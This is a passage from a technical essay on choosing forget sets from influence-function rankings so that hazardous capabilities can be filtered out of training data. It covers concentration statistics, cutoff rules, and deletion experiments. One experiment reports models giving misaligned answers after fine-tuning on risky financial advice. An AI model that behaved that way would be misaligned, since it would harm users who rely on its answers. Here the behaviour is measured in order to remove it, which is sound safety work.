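The number of documents a forget set needs depends on how unevenly influence is spread across the ranking. Influence is concentrated if a small share of the documents accounts for most of the total positive influence, and diffuse if most of it is spread over a large share. In the invented corpus, the top 1% of documents (105 of 10,455) account for 60% of the hazard influence, compared with 1% if every document had the same score.

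Errors can make a ranking look more concentrated than it is. In the invented corpus, the five noisy outliers supply 15 of those 60 points, and without them the top 1% would hold about 54% of what remains. Concentration also doesn't measure absolute size, so a query can have highly concentrated influence even if its largest score is tiny.

### What the scores of single queries look like

Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's answer comes from a handful of training sequences or from many. For each query, they scanned more than 5 million sequences with the 52-billion-parameter model and fitted several families of curves to the 500 highest scores (the top 0.01%). A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, each doubling of the score divides the number of sequences that reach it by the same factor. Under an exponential curve, one of the alternatives, each doubling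 would divide that number by a larger factor than the last, so very high scores would be much rarer.

The exponent of a power law measures how quickly the high scores thin out, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Grosse and colleagues report the heaviest tails for a query about paperclips, the shutdown query and a query about water, with exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. Most of their other queries seem to have exponents between 3 and 5.

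They also measured concentration without fitting a curve. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

One percent of a pretraining corpus is still a lot of text. In a scan of 5 million sequences it is 50,000, so influence can be concentrated in a small share of the corpus and still be spread across many documents. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the answers they studied were learned from many sequences together. No score they plotted exceeded 1, and the answers contain far more information than that. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, which raises the log-probability by 11.5. If influence added up and no document scored above 0.1, at least 115 documents would have to contribute.

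### Positive scores that cancel out

The figure of 12% to 52% counts only positive scores. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure and suspect it understates the concentration. Many sequences may push an answer's probability up or down almost at random, with effects that largely cancel. Counting only the positive scores removes this cancellation and inflates the total.

A forget set chosen to cover a share of the positive influence can consist mostly of documents that scored above zero by chance. Suppose 100 documents each have a true influence of 1.0 on a query, and a million others each score +0.001 or −0.001 by chance, in equal numbers. The chance scores cancel out, so all the scores add up to 100. The positive scores alone add up to 600, and the 100 influential documents account for only 17% of that. A developer who wanted to remove 90% of the positive influence would have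 to delete those 100 documents and 440,000 of the others.

The biosecurity experiment by Quirke and colleagues hints at such cancellation. Deleting the top 10% of fine-tuning tokens raised the loss about 20 times as much as deleting a random 10%. If the effects were additive, a random tenth would carry a tenth of the net influence. The top tenth would then carry about twice the net total, and the other nine-tenths would together have to make the model slightly worse at the questions. Redundancy could also explain the gap. Either way, the share of positive influence above a cutoff poorly predicts the effect of deletion.

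### From an exponent to the size of a forget set

The exponent a can be used to estimate a rough size for the forget set, but the estimate depends on how a is defined, and Grosse and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about this. In its printed distribution function, the share of scores above x falls as x to the power −a. But the paper also states that all three tails have an infinite standard deviation, which is true only if a is the exponent of the density. The share above x then falls more slowly, as x to the power −(a − 1). The calculation below uses the density definition, as does *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, an article on the mathematics of these curves.

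Let the scores start at a minimum x₀ and have a density proportional to x⁻ᵃ. Integrating the density from x upwards gives the fraction p of documents that score above x:

p = (x/x₀)^−(a−1)

To get the share W of the total influence that these documents hold, multiply the density by the score before integrating, and divide by the same integral taken from x₀:

W = (x/x₀)^−(a−2)

This needs a to be greater than 2, since otherwise the total is infinite. Eliminating x/x₀ leaves a direct relation between the two:

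W = p^((a−2)/(a−1)), and therefore p = W^((a−1)/(a−2))

For the shutdown query, (a − 2)/(a − 1) is 0.28/1.28, or about 0.22, so the top 1% hold 0.01^0.22, or about 37%. The table gives the results for all three exponents. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the positively scored documents.

| Exponent | Influence held by the top 1% | Documents needed for 50% of influence | Documents needed for 90% of influence |
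|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 66% | 0.05% | 31% |
| 2.28 | 37% | 4% | 62% |
| 2.57 | 19% | 15% | 75% |

Even for the most concentrated query, it takes almost a third of the positively scored documents to reach 90% of the cumulative influence. One document in 2,000 is enough to reach 50%, so the 90% set is more than 600 times as large. With any cutoff based on cumulative influence, raising the target can therefore turn a small forget set into one that includes much of the corpus.

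Almost everything in such a large set would be harmless. In a corpus of 100 million documents, half of them with positive scores, the 90% set has nearly 16 million documents at an exponent of 2.1. If it included all of the roughly 20,000 papers that EleutherAI describes as biorisk proxy knowledge, they would make up about one document in 800.

### Why these sizes are only an illustration

The calculation takes a curve fitted to the top 0.01% of scores and extends it to all the positive scores. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* warns that few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, and that the form usually breaks down at small values. The monograph *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes, in discussing Pareto's law of wealth, that figures computed from an assumed law can fit the data much worse than the law itself seems to.

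The fit is poor at the bottom of the range. With these exponents, half the positive scores would lie within a factor of two of the smallest one. Real influence scores run continuously through zero, and a great many are probably negligible. These documents raise the document count but add almost nothing to total influence, so the share of documents needed to reach 90% is probably smaller than the table suggests.

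At the top of the range, the formula can give too much weight to a few documents. With an exponent of 2.1 and 5 million documents, it assigns about a quarter of all the influence to the highest-ranked document, which is hard to reconcile with answers learned from many sequences together. With an exponent of 2.57, the same document would hold 0.4%.

The result is also very sensitive to the exponent near 2. An estimate of 2.1 from 500 scores has a standard error of about 0.05. Reaching 90% would take 11% of the positively scored documents at an exponent of 2.05 and 45% at 2.15. If the printed distribution function were right, the top 1% would hold only 6% to 9% for the three queries, and reaching 90% would take 82% to 84% of the documents.

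A developer who has already scored the documents can sort the scores and add them up instead. The exponent is more useful for estimating how many high-scoring documents lie outside a sample, as Grosse and colleagues did.

### Steeper slopes for reasoning than for facts

Ruis and colleagues found that, in their larger model, influence was more concentrated for arithmetic than for facts. One might expect the reverse, since a few documents state a given fact and a great many show how to do arithmetic. For each query, they plotted score against rank for the top 500 documents on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. A steeper line means that scores fall faster and more of the influence comes from the highest-ranked documents.

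For questions that the 35-billion-parameter model answered correctly, the average slope was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. For questions it got wrong, the slopes were −0.38 and −0.34. For the smaller model's correct answers, the slopes differed slightly in the same direction (−0.36 for reasoning and −0.34 for facts), but the difference disappeared when Ruis and colleagues compared all the queries.

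They suggest this may be because a model has to see a fact many times before it memorises it, which would spread the influence over all the documents that repeat the fact. They note in support that the answer to a factual question often appeared several times among the top 500 documents for that question.

Ruis and colleagues also suspect noise, since one wrong score at the top of a ranking makes the line steeper. The steepest line, at −0.45, was for a question about the slope between two points, and its top document was about a 1946 lunar eclipse, with no visible connection to the question. Seemingly irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller model's. But they argue that noise should affect factual and reasoning questions alike, so it can't easily account for a difference between them.

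The dispute hardly affects the size of a forget set. If scores fall with rank r as r⁻ˢ, then s = 1/(a − 1), and the top fraction p of documents holds a share p^(1−s) of the influence. Slopes s of 0.36 for reasoning and 0.32 for facts correspond to exponents a of about 3.8 and 4.1. The top 1% would then hold about 5% of the influence for reasoning and 4% for facts. In both cases, covering 90% of the influence would take about 85% of the positively scored documents.

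These slopes are much flatter than those of the three heavy-tailed queries, whose exponents correspond to slopes between 0.64 and 0.91. Ruis and colleagues counted directly and found about 20% of the positive total in the top 5% of documents, which also suggests fairly diffuse influence. The formula would have predicted 13% to 15%, another sign that it makes influence look too diffuse when fitted only to the far tail. The percentages from Ruis and colleagues also leave out negative scores, and they share Grosse and colleagues' doubts about whether such a measure makes sense.

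Single documents usually influenced reasoning answers less than factual answers, so the top of a reasoning ranking can hold a larger share of a smaller total. A steeper slope therefore doesn't mean that each top document has more influence.

### From one query to a whole capability

A capability score averages influence over many queries. Averaging cancels noise, which makes influence look more concentrated. But it also brings in the documents that matter for each query, which makes influence more diffuse unless the queries depend on the same documents.

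The earlier example with a million noisy documents shows both effects. Suppose it now has 100 queries, each with independent noise. Averaging shrinks a typical noise score by a factor of ten, and the positive noise adds up to about 40 instead of 500. The real influence still adds up to 100, but the number of documents it comes from depends on how much the queries have in common.

| Queries | Documents with real influence | Share of positive influence they hold |
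|---|---|---|
| One query | 100 | 17% |
| 100 queries that depend on the same documents | 100 | 71% |
| 100 queries that each depend on different documents | 10,000 | 71% |

If the queries for a capability depend on the same documents, the capability can be easier to remove from the corpus than the noisy ranking for a single query suggests. If they depend on different documents, the forget set has to be 100 times as large to cover the same share of the influence.

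Real capabilities probably lie between these extremes. In Cohere's smaller model, document scores were far more alike between slope questions than between factual ones. This suggests that a capability made up of many separate facts is closer to the last row of the table, and one that consists of a single procedure is closer to the row above it. The WMDP biosecurity questions are mostly factual, so they would be near the last row. But facts about one field may share more background than trivia about mountains and libraries do, so the comparison could exaggerate how diffuse the influence on WMDP would be. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap for hazardous questions.

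This also weakens any forecast based on one of Grosse and colleagues' exponents. Each exponent describes one answer to one prompt, but a developer would need the same kind of curve for the capability score.

### Recent measurements

The closest thing to a capability-level measurement comes from a study of a mechanism inside small models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, components that detect when a token has occurred before and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. They replaced the query with a measure of how well such a head does this on random repeated sequences. They scored every training sample from the period in which the heads formed, so the result doesn't depend on a random sample of the data.

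The scores again followed a power law, and the top 10% of samples accounted for up to 50% of the cumulative influence. The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Since the mechanism copies repeated text, even the meaningless strings are plausibly a real cause of it.

However, when Chen and colleagues left out a random 95% of the samples from training during that period, the heads still developed to some extent. Deleting the most influential samples suppressed or delayed the heads, but the models eventually reached similar levels. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training data as a whole produces the heads, and that high-influence samples mainly affect how fast they develop. So a top-heavy ranking doesn't guarantee that a capability depends on the documents at the top. Those documents may only speed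 up learning that would happen more slowly with almost any text. Copying repeated text is an extreme case, though, because repetition is far more widespread in a corpus than specialist knowledge of pathogens.

Fine-tuning experiments show much sharper concentration. Kowal and colleagues found that training on only the top 10% to 20% of the data, as ranked by several attribution methods, could produce models that behaved worse than training on all of it. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an "evil" score of roughly 1%, while training on the selected part gave around 10%. The rest of the data evidently diluted or counteracted the behaviour. Half of each dataset was benign by design, though, so a large part of it was unlikely to contribute.

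*Small edits, large models* used MAGIC to rank 236 training documents by their influence on 80 queries about animal welfare. About half the documents were Wikipedia edits from one advocacy effort, and these edits took all of the top ten places in each of five training runs. On general queries, they took about half of the top places, as chance would predict. These counts don't measure the edits' share of the total influence, and the collection was built around one topic, so it had almost no background text that could share the influence.

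These fine-tuning results probably overstate how concentrated the influence on a hazardous capability would be in pretraining data. Pretraining data covers the same science in textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and papers, so the influence can be spread across all of them.

No published study appears to report what share of the influence on a hazardous capability comes from the top 1% or 10% of pretraining documents. A developer could estimate this from a random sample, but if the scores are heavy-tailed, the sample tends to miss the highest ones. Under a power law with exponent a, the largest score grows with the number of documents n as n^(1/(a−1)), so at an exponent of 2.1, scoring ten times as many documents would typically make the top score about eight times as high. A better design would score every document that a classifier marks as specialist, add a random sample of everything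 else, and give each sampled document extra weight to represent those left out. Repeating the calculation with one query, ten queries and the whole test would show how quickly the influence spreads across documents as the capability gets broader.

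## Rules for choosing the cutoff

To turn an influence ranking into a forget set, a developer needs a rule for choosing the cutoff. The rule can set how much data to delete, how influential a document must be to be included, how much of the total influence to remove, or how much damage to the model's other abilities to accept.

### Fixed sizes and minimum scores

The simplest rule deletes a fixed number or percentage of the documents. Quirke and colleagues deleted the top 10% of tokens in their biosecurity experiment, which let them compare the result with random deletion of the same size. The rule assumes the developer already knows roughly how much of the corpus matters. In the invented corpus, the top 1% is 105 documents: the outliers, the specialist papers, the textbooks and 50 introductory texts. If the corpus had ten times as much ordinary text, the top 1% would be about 1,005 documents,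 including 550 ordinary pages, even though the hazardous material would be the same.

A minimum score avoids this, because ordinary pages that score below it stay out of the forget set however many there are. This rule assumes that a given score means the same thing everywhere. That is roughly true of EK-FAC scores for one model and one set of queries, where a score of 0.1 corresponds to an answer becoming about 10% more likely. But the scale changes with the model. For each of five queries, Grosse and colleagues show an influential sequence at two model sizes. The scores range from 0.122 to 2.57 for the 810-million-parameter model and from 0.015 to 0.126 for the 52-billion-parameter model. A minimum of 0.13 would select four of the five sequences for the small model and none for the large one.

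### A share of the cumulative influence

A cumulative-influence cutoff adds up the positive scores from the top of the ranking and stops when the sum reaches a chosen share of the total. For the invented corpus, ranked by hazard influence, it gives these forget sets:

| Target share of hazard influence | Documents deleted | Last kind of document reached | Share of control influence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
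| 35% | 15 | Specialist hazardous papers | 20% |
| 55% | 55 | Advanced textbooks | 35% |
| 75% | 255 | Introductory science | 66% |
| 85% | 455 | Code | 81% |
| 90% | about 3,790 | Everything else | 87% |

The five noisy outliers account for 15 of the first 35 points of hazard influence and for nearly all of the control influence in that row. Raising the target from 35% to 55% adds the textbooks, and with them 15 points of control influence. The next 20 points of hazard influence add 30 points of control influence. Going from 85% to 90% makes the forget set eight times as large, because each ordinary page contributes so little. The power-law estimates in the previous section showed the same kind of jump.

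A variant sets a target change instead of a share. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, test whether the conclusions of economics papers depend on a handful of observations. They delete the highest-scoring observations one by one until the scores add up to a change that would reverse the conclusion. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) uses the same rule for studies of gene activity. For a hazardous capability, the target could be a return to guessing, which with four options means a probability of 0.25 for the right one. If the model typically gives the right option a probability of 0.6, its log-probability must fall by 0.88.

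Sometimes the sum of all the positive scores is smaller than the target change. Broderick and colleagues caution that this shows only that no small deletion could achieve the change, because the estimate is unreliable for large deletions.

### Bends, noise floors and limits on lost capability

Another rule is to cut at the bend in the curve, where a few high scores give way to a long tail. This assumes that the documents form two distinct groups. The invented corpus contains distinct groups, but the position of the bend still depends on how one measures it. Leaving aside the outliers' small step, the largest absolute drop, from 2.0 to 0.5, comes after 15 documents, while the largest proportional drop, from 0.05 to 0.0015, comes after 455.

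Real scores may have no bend. Grosse and colleagues found that scores follow a power law for most queries, and a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes it seems to bend, but the position of the bend depends on how many documents the developer plots. Suppose the document at rank r has a score of 1/r, and the developer picks the point furthest below a straight line from the first document to the nth. The line has a slope of −1/n and the curve has a slope of −1/r². The gap between them is largest where the slopes are equal, at r = √n, so the bend appears at rank 1,000 with a million documents and at rank 10,000 with 100 million.

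A noise floor is meant to separate real influence from chance. The developer draws many sets of random queries on unrelated subjects and scores every document on each set. A document enters the forget set only if its hazard score exceeds, say, 99.9% of its own scores on the random sets. This should exclude the outliers, which score high on everything. A single floor for all documents would let them in, because a score of 3.0 is far above what most documents get on any set of queries.

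Even if the floor works as intended, one document in 1,000 passes by chance, or 100,000 in a corpus of 100 million. The floor also tests whether an influence is detectable, not whether it is large. Averaging over four times as many queries halves the random error and lowers the floor, so more documents pass even though none has become more influential.

The developer can also set a limit on lost harmless capability and add documents in ranked order until the control influence of the forget set reaches it. In the invented corpus, a limit of 25% allows the outliers, the ten papers and 12 textbooks. The outliers account for 19 of the 25 points. If the developer removes them from the ranking first, a limit of 25% of the remaining control influence allows the papers, all 40 textbooks and 25 introductory texts, and the genuine hazard influence in the forget set rises from 26 to 42.5.

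An advantage of this rule is that the developer must decide how much loss is acceptable. But it guarantees nothing about the remaining hazard, and it protects only the abilities that the control tasks cover. Control influence is only an estimate of the loss, so the developer would still need to retrain at several cutoffs to measure the actual loss.

### Why a share of influence is not a share of capability

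Deleting half of the hazard influence will not necessarily halve the hazardous capability, partly because more than one document can state the same fact. In the invented example below, documents A and B do so, and a four-option question tests that fact.

| Documents left in the training data | Probability of the right answer | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.88 | 0.022 |
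| Only B | 0.88 | 0.022 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 1.281 |

Documents A and B each have an influence of 0.022, so adding their scores predicts a fall of about 0.045 if the developer deletes both. The actual fall is 28 times as large, and the model then does no better than guessing. A cutoff between A and B deletes only one of them and has almost no effect.

The total influence is also a strange quantity to take a share of. If training reaches an exact minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the documents cancel out, and so do their influence scores:

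Σ I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Broderick and colleagues note that the scores sum to zero for the estimators they study. This is because reducing the weight of every document by the same factor leaves the best parameters unchanged. In the invented corpus, the positive scores totaling 100 would then come with negative scores totaling −100, and the formula would predict that deleting the entire corpus changes nothing. Developers stop training language models before the loss reaches an exact minimum, so the real total need not be zero. But the sum of the positive scores does not represent the whole capability, so 35% of that sum does not represent 35% of the capability.

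Accuracy adds a further complication because it doesn't change in proportion to log-probability. Suppose that on each of 100 questions the model gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each wrong option 0.1. The right option's log-probability is then higher than each wrong option's by ln 7, or about 1.95. If a forget set reduces this gap by 1.0 on every question, the model still answers all 100 correctly. If another reduces it by 2.0 on 50 questions and has no effect on the others, the average reduction is also 1.0, but accuracy falls to 50%.

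### Deleting documents in groups

An influence score is a first-order estimate of the effect of a small change in one document's weight. Adding up these scores to estimate the effect of removing a whole forget set is more reliable when the set is small.

Broderick and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad class of statistical models. When at most a share α of the data is deleted, the error of the estimate is at most C₁α and the change itself is at most C₂√α, for constants C₁ and C₂. Cutting α from 1% to 0.01% divides the limit on the error by 100 but the limit on the change by only 10. They don't expect the constants to be useful in practice, but in a simulated regression the approximation was very good for deletions below 2.5%. In the invented corpus, the 35% cutoff deletes 0.14% of the documents and the 90% cutoff deletes 36%.

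Small deletions can also have large effects. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that removing one of about 16,500 households changed the estimated effect on profits from negative to positive. Removing 15 produced a statistically significant positive result. They confirmed both results by rerunning the analysis. The models in this study have only a few parameters and the original estimate was close to zero, so the example doesn't show that a few documents control a language model's abilities.

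*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared summed scores with the results of retraining for larger deletions. The experiments used logistic regression on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, many made up of similar or highly influential examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the effect, often by a lot. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, and they left open whether their findings hold for neural networks.

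Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show why the sums can be too low. In linear regression, removing c identical copies of an example has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy, a measure of how strongly the fitted line depends on it. If four copies each have a leverage of 0.2, removing all four has 16 times the effect of removing one. If each has a leverage of 0.01, because many other examples constrain the line in the same way, the factor is 4.1. If language models behave similarly, the summed influence of a growing forget set could rise smoothly while a capability collapses suddenly, as the last documents that teach it are deleted. That could happen to ordinary chemistry as well as to a hazardous skill.

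Interactions between examples can also reduce the combined effect of removing them. Hu and colleagues prove that removing two examples can have less effect than removing one of them, even when each has a positive effect alone. Choosing the top-ranked documents can therefore give the wrong forget set even if every individual score is exact.

A natural remedy is to delete the top document, retrain, score the rest again and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) looked for sets of less than 1% of the data whose removal would reverse the result of a linear regression. Methods that add up individual effects missed some of these sets because influential points masked one another's effects. Repeated removal was the only method that passed all the paper's tests. Hu and colleagues found that it also beat one-pass selection for a small neural network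 trained on handwritten digits. But for a language model, choosing 455 documents this way would take 455 training runs. Scoring again only after each large batch of deletions would take less compute, but would miss interactions within a batch.

Repeated removal can fail too, because it never puts a document back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five data points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. For the slope of a fitted line, they show that the best set of a given size consists of the points with the highest values of

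w + ηc

Here w is a point's own score, c is the curvature it supplies and η is the change in slope that the best set achieves. A point with w = 1.0 and c = 0.1 ranks above one with w = 0.9 and c = 0.6 when η is below 0.2, and below it when η is above 0.2. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the set, because η does. The best forget set of 50 documents may not contain the best set of 40, in which case no single ranking can produce both sets at different cutoffs.

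Konrad and Kuschnig's method finds the best set exactly, but only for problems with this simple structure. For a language model, the regression results suggest using summed scores to compare possible forget sets rather than to predict the effect of forgetting each one. Even the comparison may be unreliable, because EK-FAC poorly predicted the results of retraining GPT-2.

### From a sample to the whole corpus

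To save computation, a developer may choose the cutoff on a sample of a few million documents and apply it to a corpus of billions. A cutoff set as a number of documents has to grow with the corpus. For example, the top 100 documents in a sample of 5 million correspond to the top 20,000 in a corpus of a billion. A percentage or a minimum score can stay the same, but estimates based on rare documents are imprecise. If one document in a million exceeds the minimum score, the sample of 5 million should contain about five of them. It could easily contain three or seven, so the estimate for the corpus could be anywhere from 600 to 1,400.

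Cumulative cutoffs set from a sample can be wrong by much more. A 1% sample of the invented corpus has about 105 documents, and more often than not it contains no outliers, specialist papers or textbooks. A typical sample has two introductory texts, two code files and about 100 ordinary pages, with a total hazard influence of 0.45. The two introductory texts score 0.1 each and together supply 44% of the total, so a developer aiming to capture 35% of the hazard influence would set the cutoff at 0.1. In the full corpus, 255 documents score at least 0.1, and they hold 75% of the hazard influence.

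About one sample in 20 contains an outlier. A single outlier would supply 87% of the influence in an otherwise typical sample, and the cutoff would be 3.0. On the full corpus, that cutoff would delete the five outliers but none of the hazardous papers. Removing outliers first prevents this error, but not the one that comes from missing the specialist papers. The sampling design from the previous section would prevent that error, because it scores every specialist document.

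### Documents near the cutoff

Small errors in the scores can cause large errors in rank, especially if scores fall slowly with rank. If scores fall with rank r as r⁻ˢ, a document whose score is 10% too low moves from rank r to rank r × 0.9^(−1/s). With s = 0.36, the slope Ruis and colleagues found for reasoning questions, it drops from rank 100,000 to about 134,000. With s = 0.91, which matches the most concentrated query Grosse and colleagues reported, it drops only to about 112,000.

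Reducing the errors by retraining is slow. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed to estimate a document's leave-one-out influence grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Konrad and Kuschnig can guarantee that estimated scores recover the right set only when its lead over the second-best set is much larger than the estimation error. In the invented corpus, a cutoff between the specialist papers at 2.0 and the textbooks at 0.5 would still separate the two groups if each score were off by up to 0.75. A cutoff after 30 documents would divide 40 textbooks with identical scores, so the choice among them would be arbitrary however precise the scores were.

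A developer can find the uncertain documents by resampling the queries, which takes no retraining if the scores for each query were saved. For example, the developer could resample the query set with replacement 1,000 times and count how often each document makes the cutoff. A document that makes it 990 times is a secure choice, while one that makes it 500 times could go either way. This captures only the uncertainty from the choice of queries, so it would also help to repeat the scoring with models trained from different random seeds.

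Swapping two documents with nearly equal scores hardly changes the summed influence, so the developer can choose between borderline documents by their content. If a textbook and a specialist hazardous paper are both borderline, it makes sense to delete the paper and keep the textbook. If several documents teach the same hazardous fact, the developer should delete them together.

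## What happens when the top-ranked documents are removed

The most direct test of an influence ranking is to delete the top-ranked documents, retrain and compare the result with that of deleting the same number at random. Researchers need the random deletion as a control because a model trained on less data often gets worse anyway:

gain from the ranking = (fall after deleting the top k) − (fall after deleting a random k)

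A ranking can pass this test just because its top documents are about the right subject. Suppose deleting 1,000 top-ranked documents lowers accuracy on biology questions by 5 points, deleting 1,000 random documents lowers it by 0.5, and deleting 1,000 random biology documents lowers it by 4. Then 3.5 points of the 4.5-point difference between the first two come from choosing biology, which a topic classifier could do, and only 1 point comes from choosing particular documents. Random removal within the same topic is therefore a stricter control, and it is the relevant one for a developer who wants to delete some biology and keep the rest.

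### Wikipedia text and reading comprehension

Ruis and colleagues ran the test with fully random controls before they applied EK-FAC to pretraining data. In each experiment they fine-tuned a model and scored the fine-tuning examples for their influence on 50 validation examples. They deleted the highest-scoring fine-tuning examples and fine-tuned the original model again with five random seeds. They also tried TracIn, which here amounts to gradient similarity without the curvature matrix. The table gives the results for the largest deletions.

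| Fine-tuning data | Examples deleted | Measure | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2 (Wikipedia text) | 300 of 4,656 | Perplexity (higher is worse) | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 2,000 of 8,000 | Accuracy | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE (multiple-choice questions) | 2,500 of 10,000 | Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Deleting EK-FAC's top-ranked documents did more damage than deleting random ones in all three experiments, at every deletion size. On DROP, plain gradient similarity matched 14 of EK-FAC's 19 points, so the curvature correction added fairly little. The accuracy results are also noisy. With 50 questions, each is worth 2 points, so the 7-point gap on RACE is between three and four questions, averaged over five runs.

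Ruis and colleagues measured the damage on the same 50 examples they had used for scoring, so the results show that EK-FAC can find data behind particular answers, but not that deleting this data would lower accuracy on similar new questions. A developer worried about hazardous capability needs evidence that it would, because an attacker will not ask the benchmark's questions. Ruis and colleagues wanted to repeat the test on pretraining data, but it was too expensive.

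### Chat behaviours that survive deletion

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported that deletion mostly failed for the general habits of a chat assistant. They started from OLMo-3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's real fine-tuning data. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added weights. They studied seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the mid-trained one:

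- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 examples with four kinds of method: EK-FAC, a probe, an activation method and an LLM judge. The probe was trained on synthetic answers with and without the behaviour. The activation method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on prompts that elicit the behaviour. The LLM judge read each example and rated how far it might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly. Rosser and Lee then deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained from the mid-trained model and compared the result with random deletion.

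Except for refusal, deleting the top 10% of examples worked no better than deleting a random 10%, and deleting the top 25% helped little. After Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 top-ranked examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also removed every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

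The model retrained without the probe's top examples for ethical frameworks showed less of that behaviour, but it also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours. Fine-tuning had failed to turn it into an assistant, so the drop was not evidence that the deletion had worked. A developer who tests only hazardous questions could similarly mistake a model that has become worse at everything for a successful removal.

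Training on coding problems alone brought back every behaviour except refusal, although bold text and the validation of feelings were weaker. Training on science and reasoning problems alone had a similar effect. These results explain why the deletions failed. If two separate parts of the data can each produce a behaviour, no small set of documents is necessary for it, so removing the top-ranked documents would not eliminate it even if the ranking were perfect.

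Training on code did not increase refusal, and deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it, as one would hope. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of those examples to the coding data, refusal returned and was higher than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%.

### A test with a known bad source

The ranking methods might have been at fault, so Rosser and Lee also tried them on data where they knew which examples caused misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the advice, but not on the conversations, makes a model give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete.

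| Method | Financial examples deleted | Ordinary examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

Deleting the documents EK-FAC ranked highest cut misalignment by 6.6 points, but random deletion cut it by 4.8, so the ranking added 1.8 points. Rosser and Lee collected about 800 answers from each model, 100 for each of eight questions. If the answers are independent, the difference between two models' misalignment rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 1.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

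EK-FAC also deleted 191 more of the financial examples than the activation method, yet the model retrained after its deletions gave misaligned answers twice as often. Some financial examples may matter far more than others, or some of the ordinary conversations may counteract them. Counting the bad documents a ranking catches is therefore a poor substitute for retraining. The judge's near-perfect score is less surprising, since reckless financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it.

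Deletion can also work when nobody has planted the bad data. In *probe based data attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire traced a harmful behaviour that emerged while a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers deleted the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest, or swapped the two answers in each pair, and retrained. Both changes reduced harmful responses to 120 held-out prompts more than the same changes based on gradient or LLM-judge rankings. Leaving out whole data sources that the probe had flagged cut the behaviour by 84%.

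### Taught everywhere or already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples. Or the mid-trained model may already have the behaviours as parts of an assistant character, so any assistant-like training brings out the whole character.

They lean towards the view that the behaviours were already present. OLMo-3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens, including instruction-following data and worked reasoning, and shares some sources with the fine-tuning data. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay" was enough to make it behave more like the fine-tuned model. This closed the whole gap for some behaviours, but it did not increase refusal.

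If mid-training had already instilled the behaviours, deletion should work better on a model that skipped that stage. Rosser and Lee repeated the test on such a model for two behaviours. Deletion worked somewhat better, especially for the validation of feelings at 10%, but still less well than they had expected. Mid-training alone doesn't easily explain the results for that behaviour, because their other tests suggest that fine-tuning taught it to the mid-trained model, and deletion still failed on that model.

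One reader of the post thought the title misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another reader tried to replicate the bold-text result with the help of an AI model and found that removing bold from the right examples did help. In that replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers when prompted in a chat format, compared with 29% in the original experiment, though a different set of questions could explain the gap. A third reader suggested combining the two explanations, so that the features that evoke a character may be spread across the text in ways no human reader would recognise.

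The low-cost fine-tuning is another reason for caution. The model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo-3. Some differences in behaviour may therefore reflect how well each retrained model worked as an assistant.

### Rewriting the influential examples

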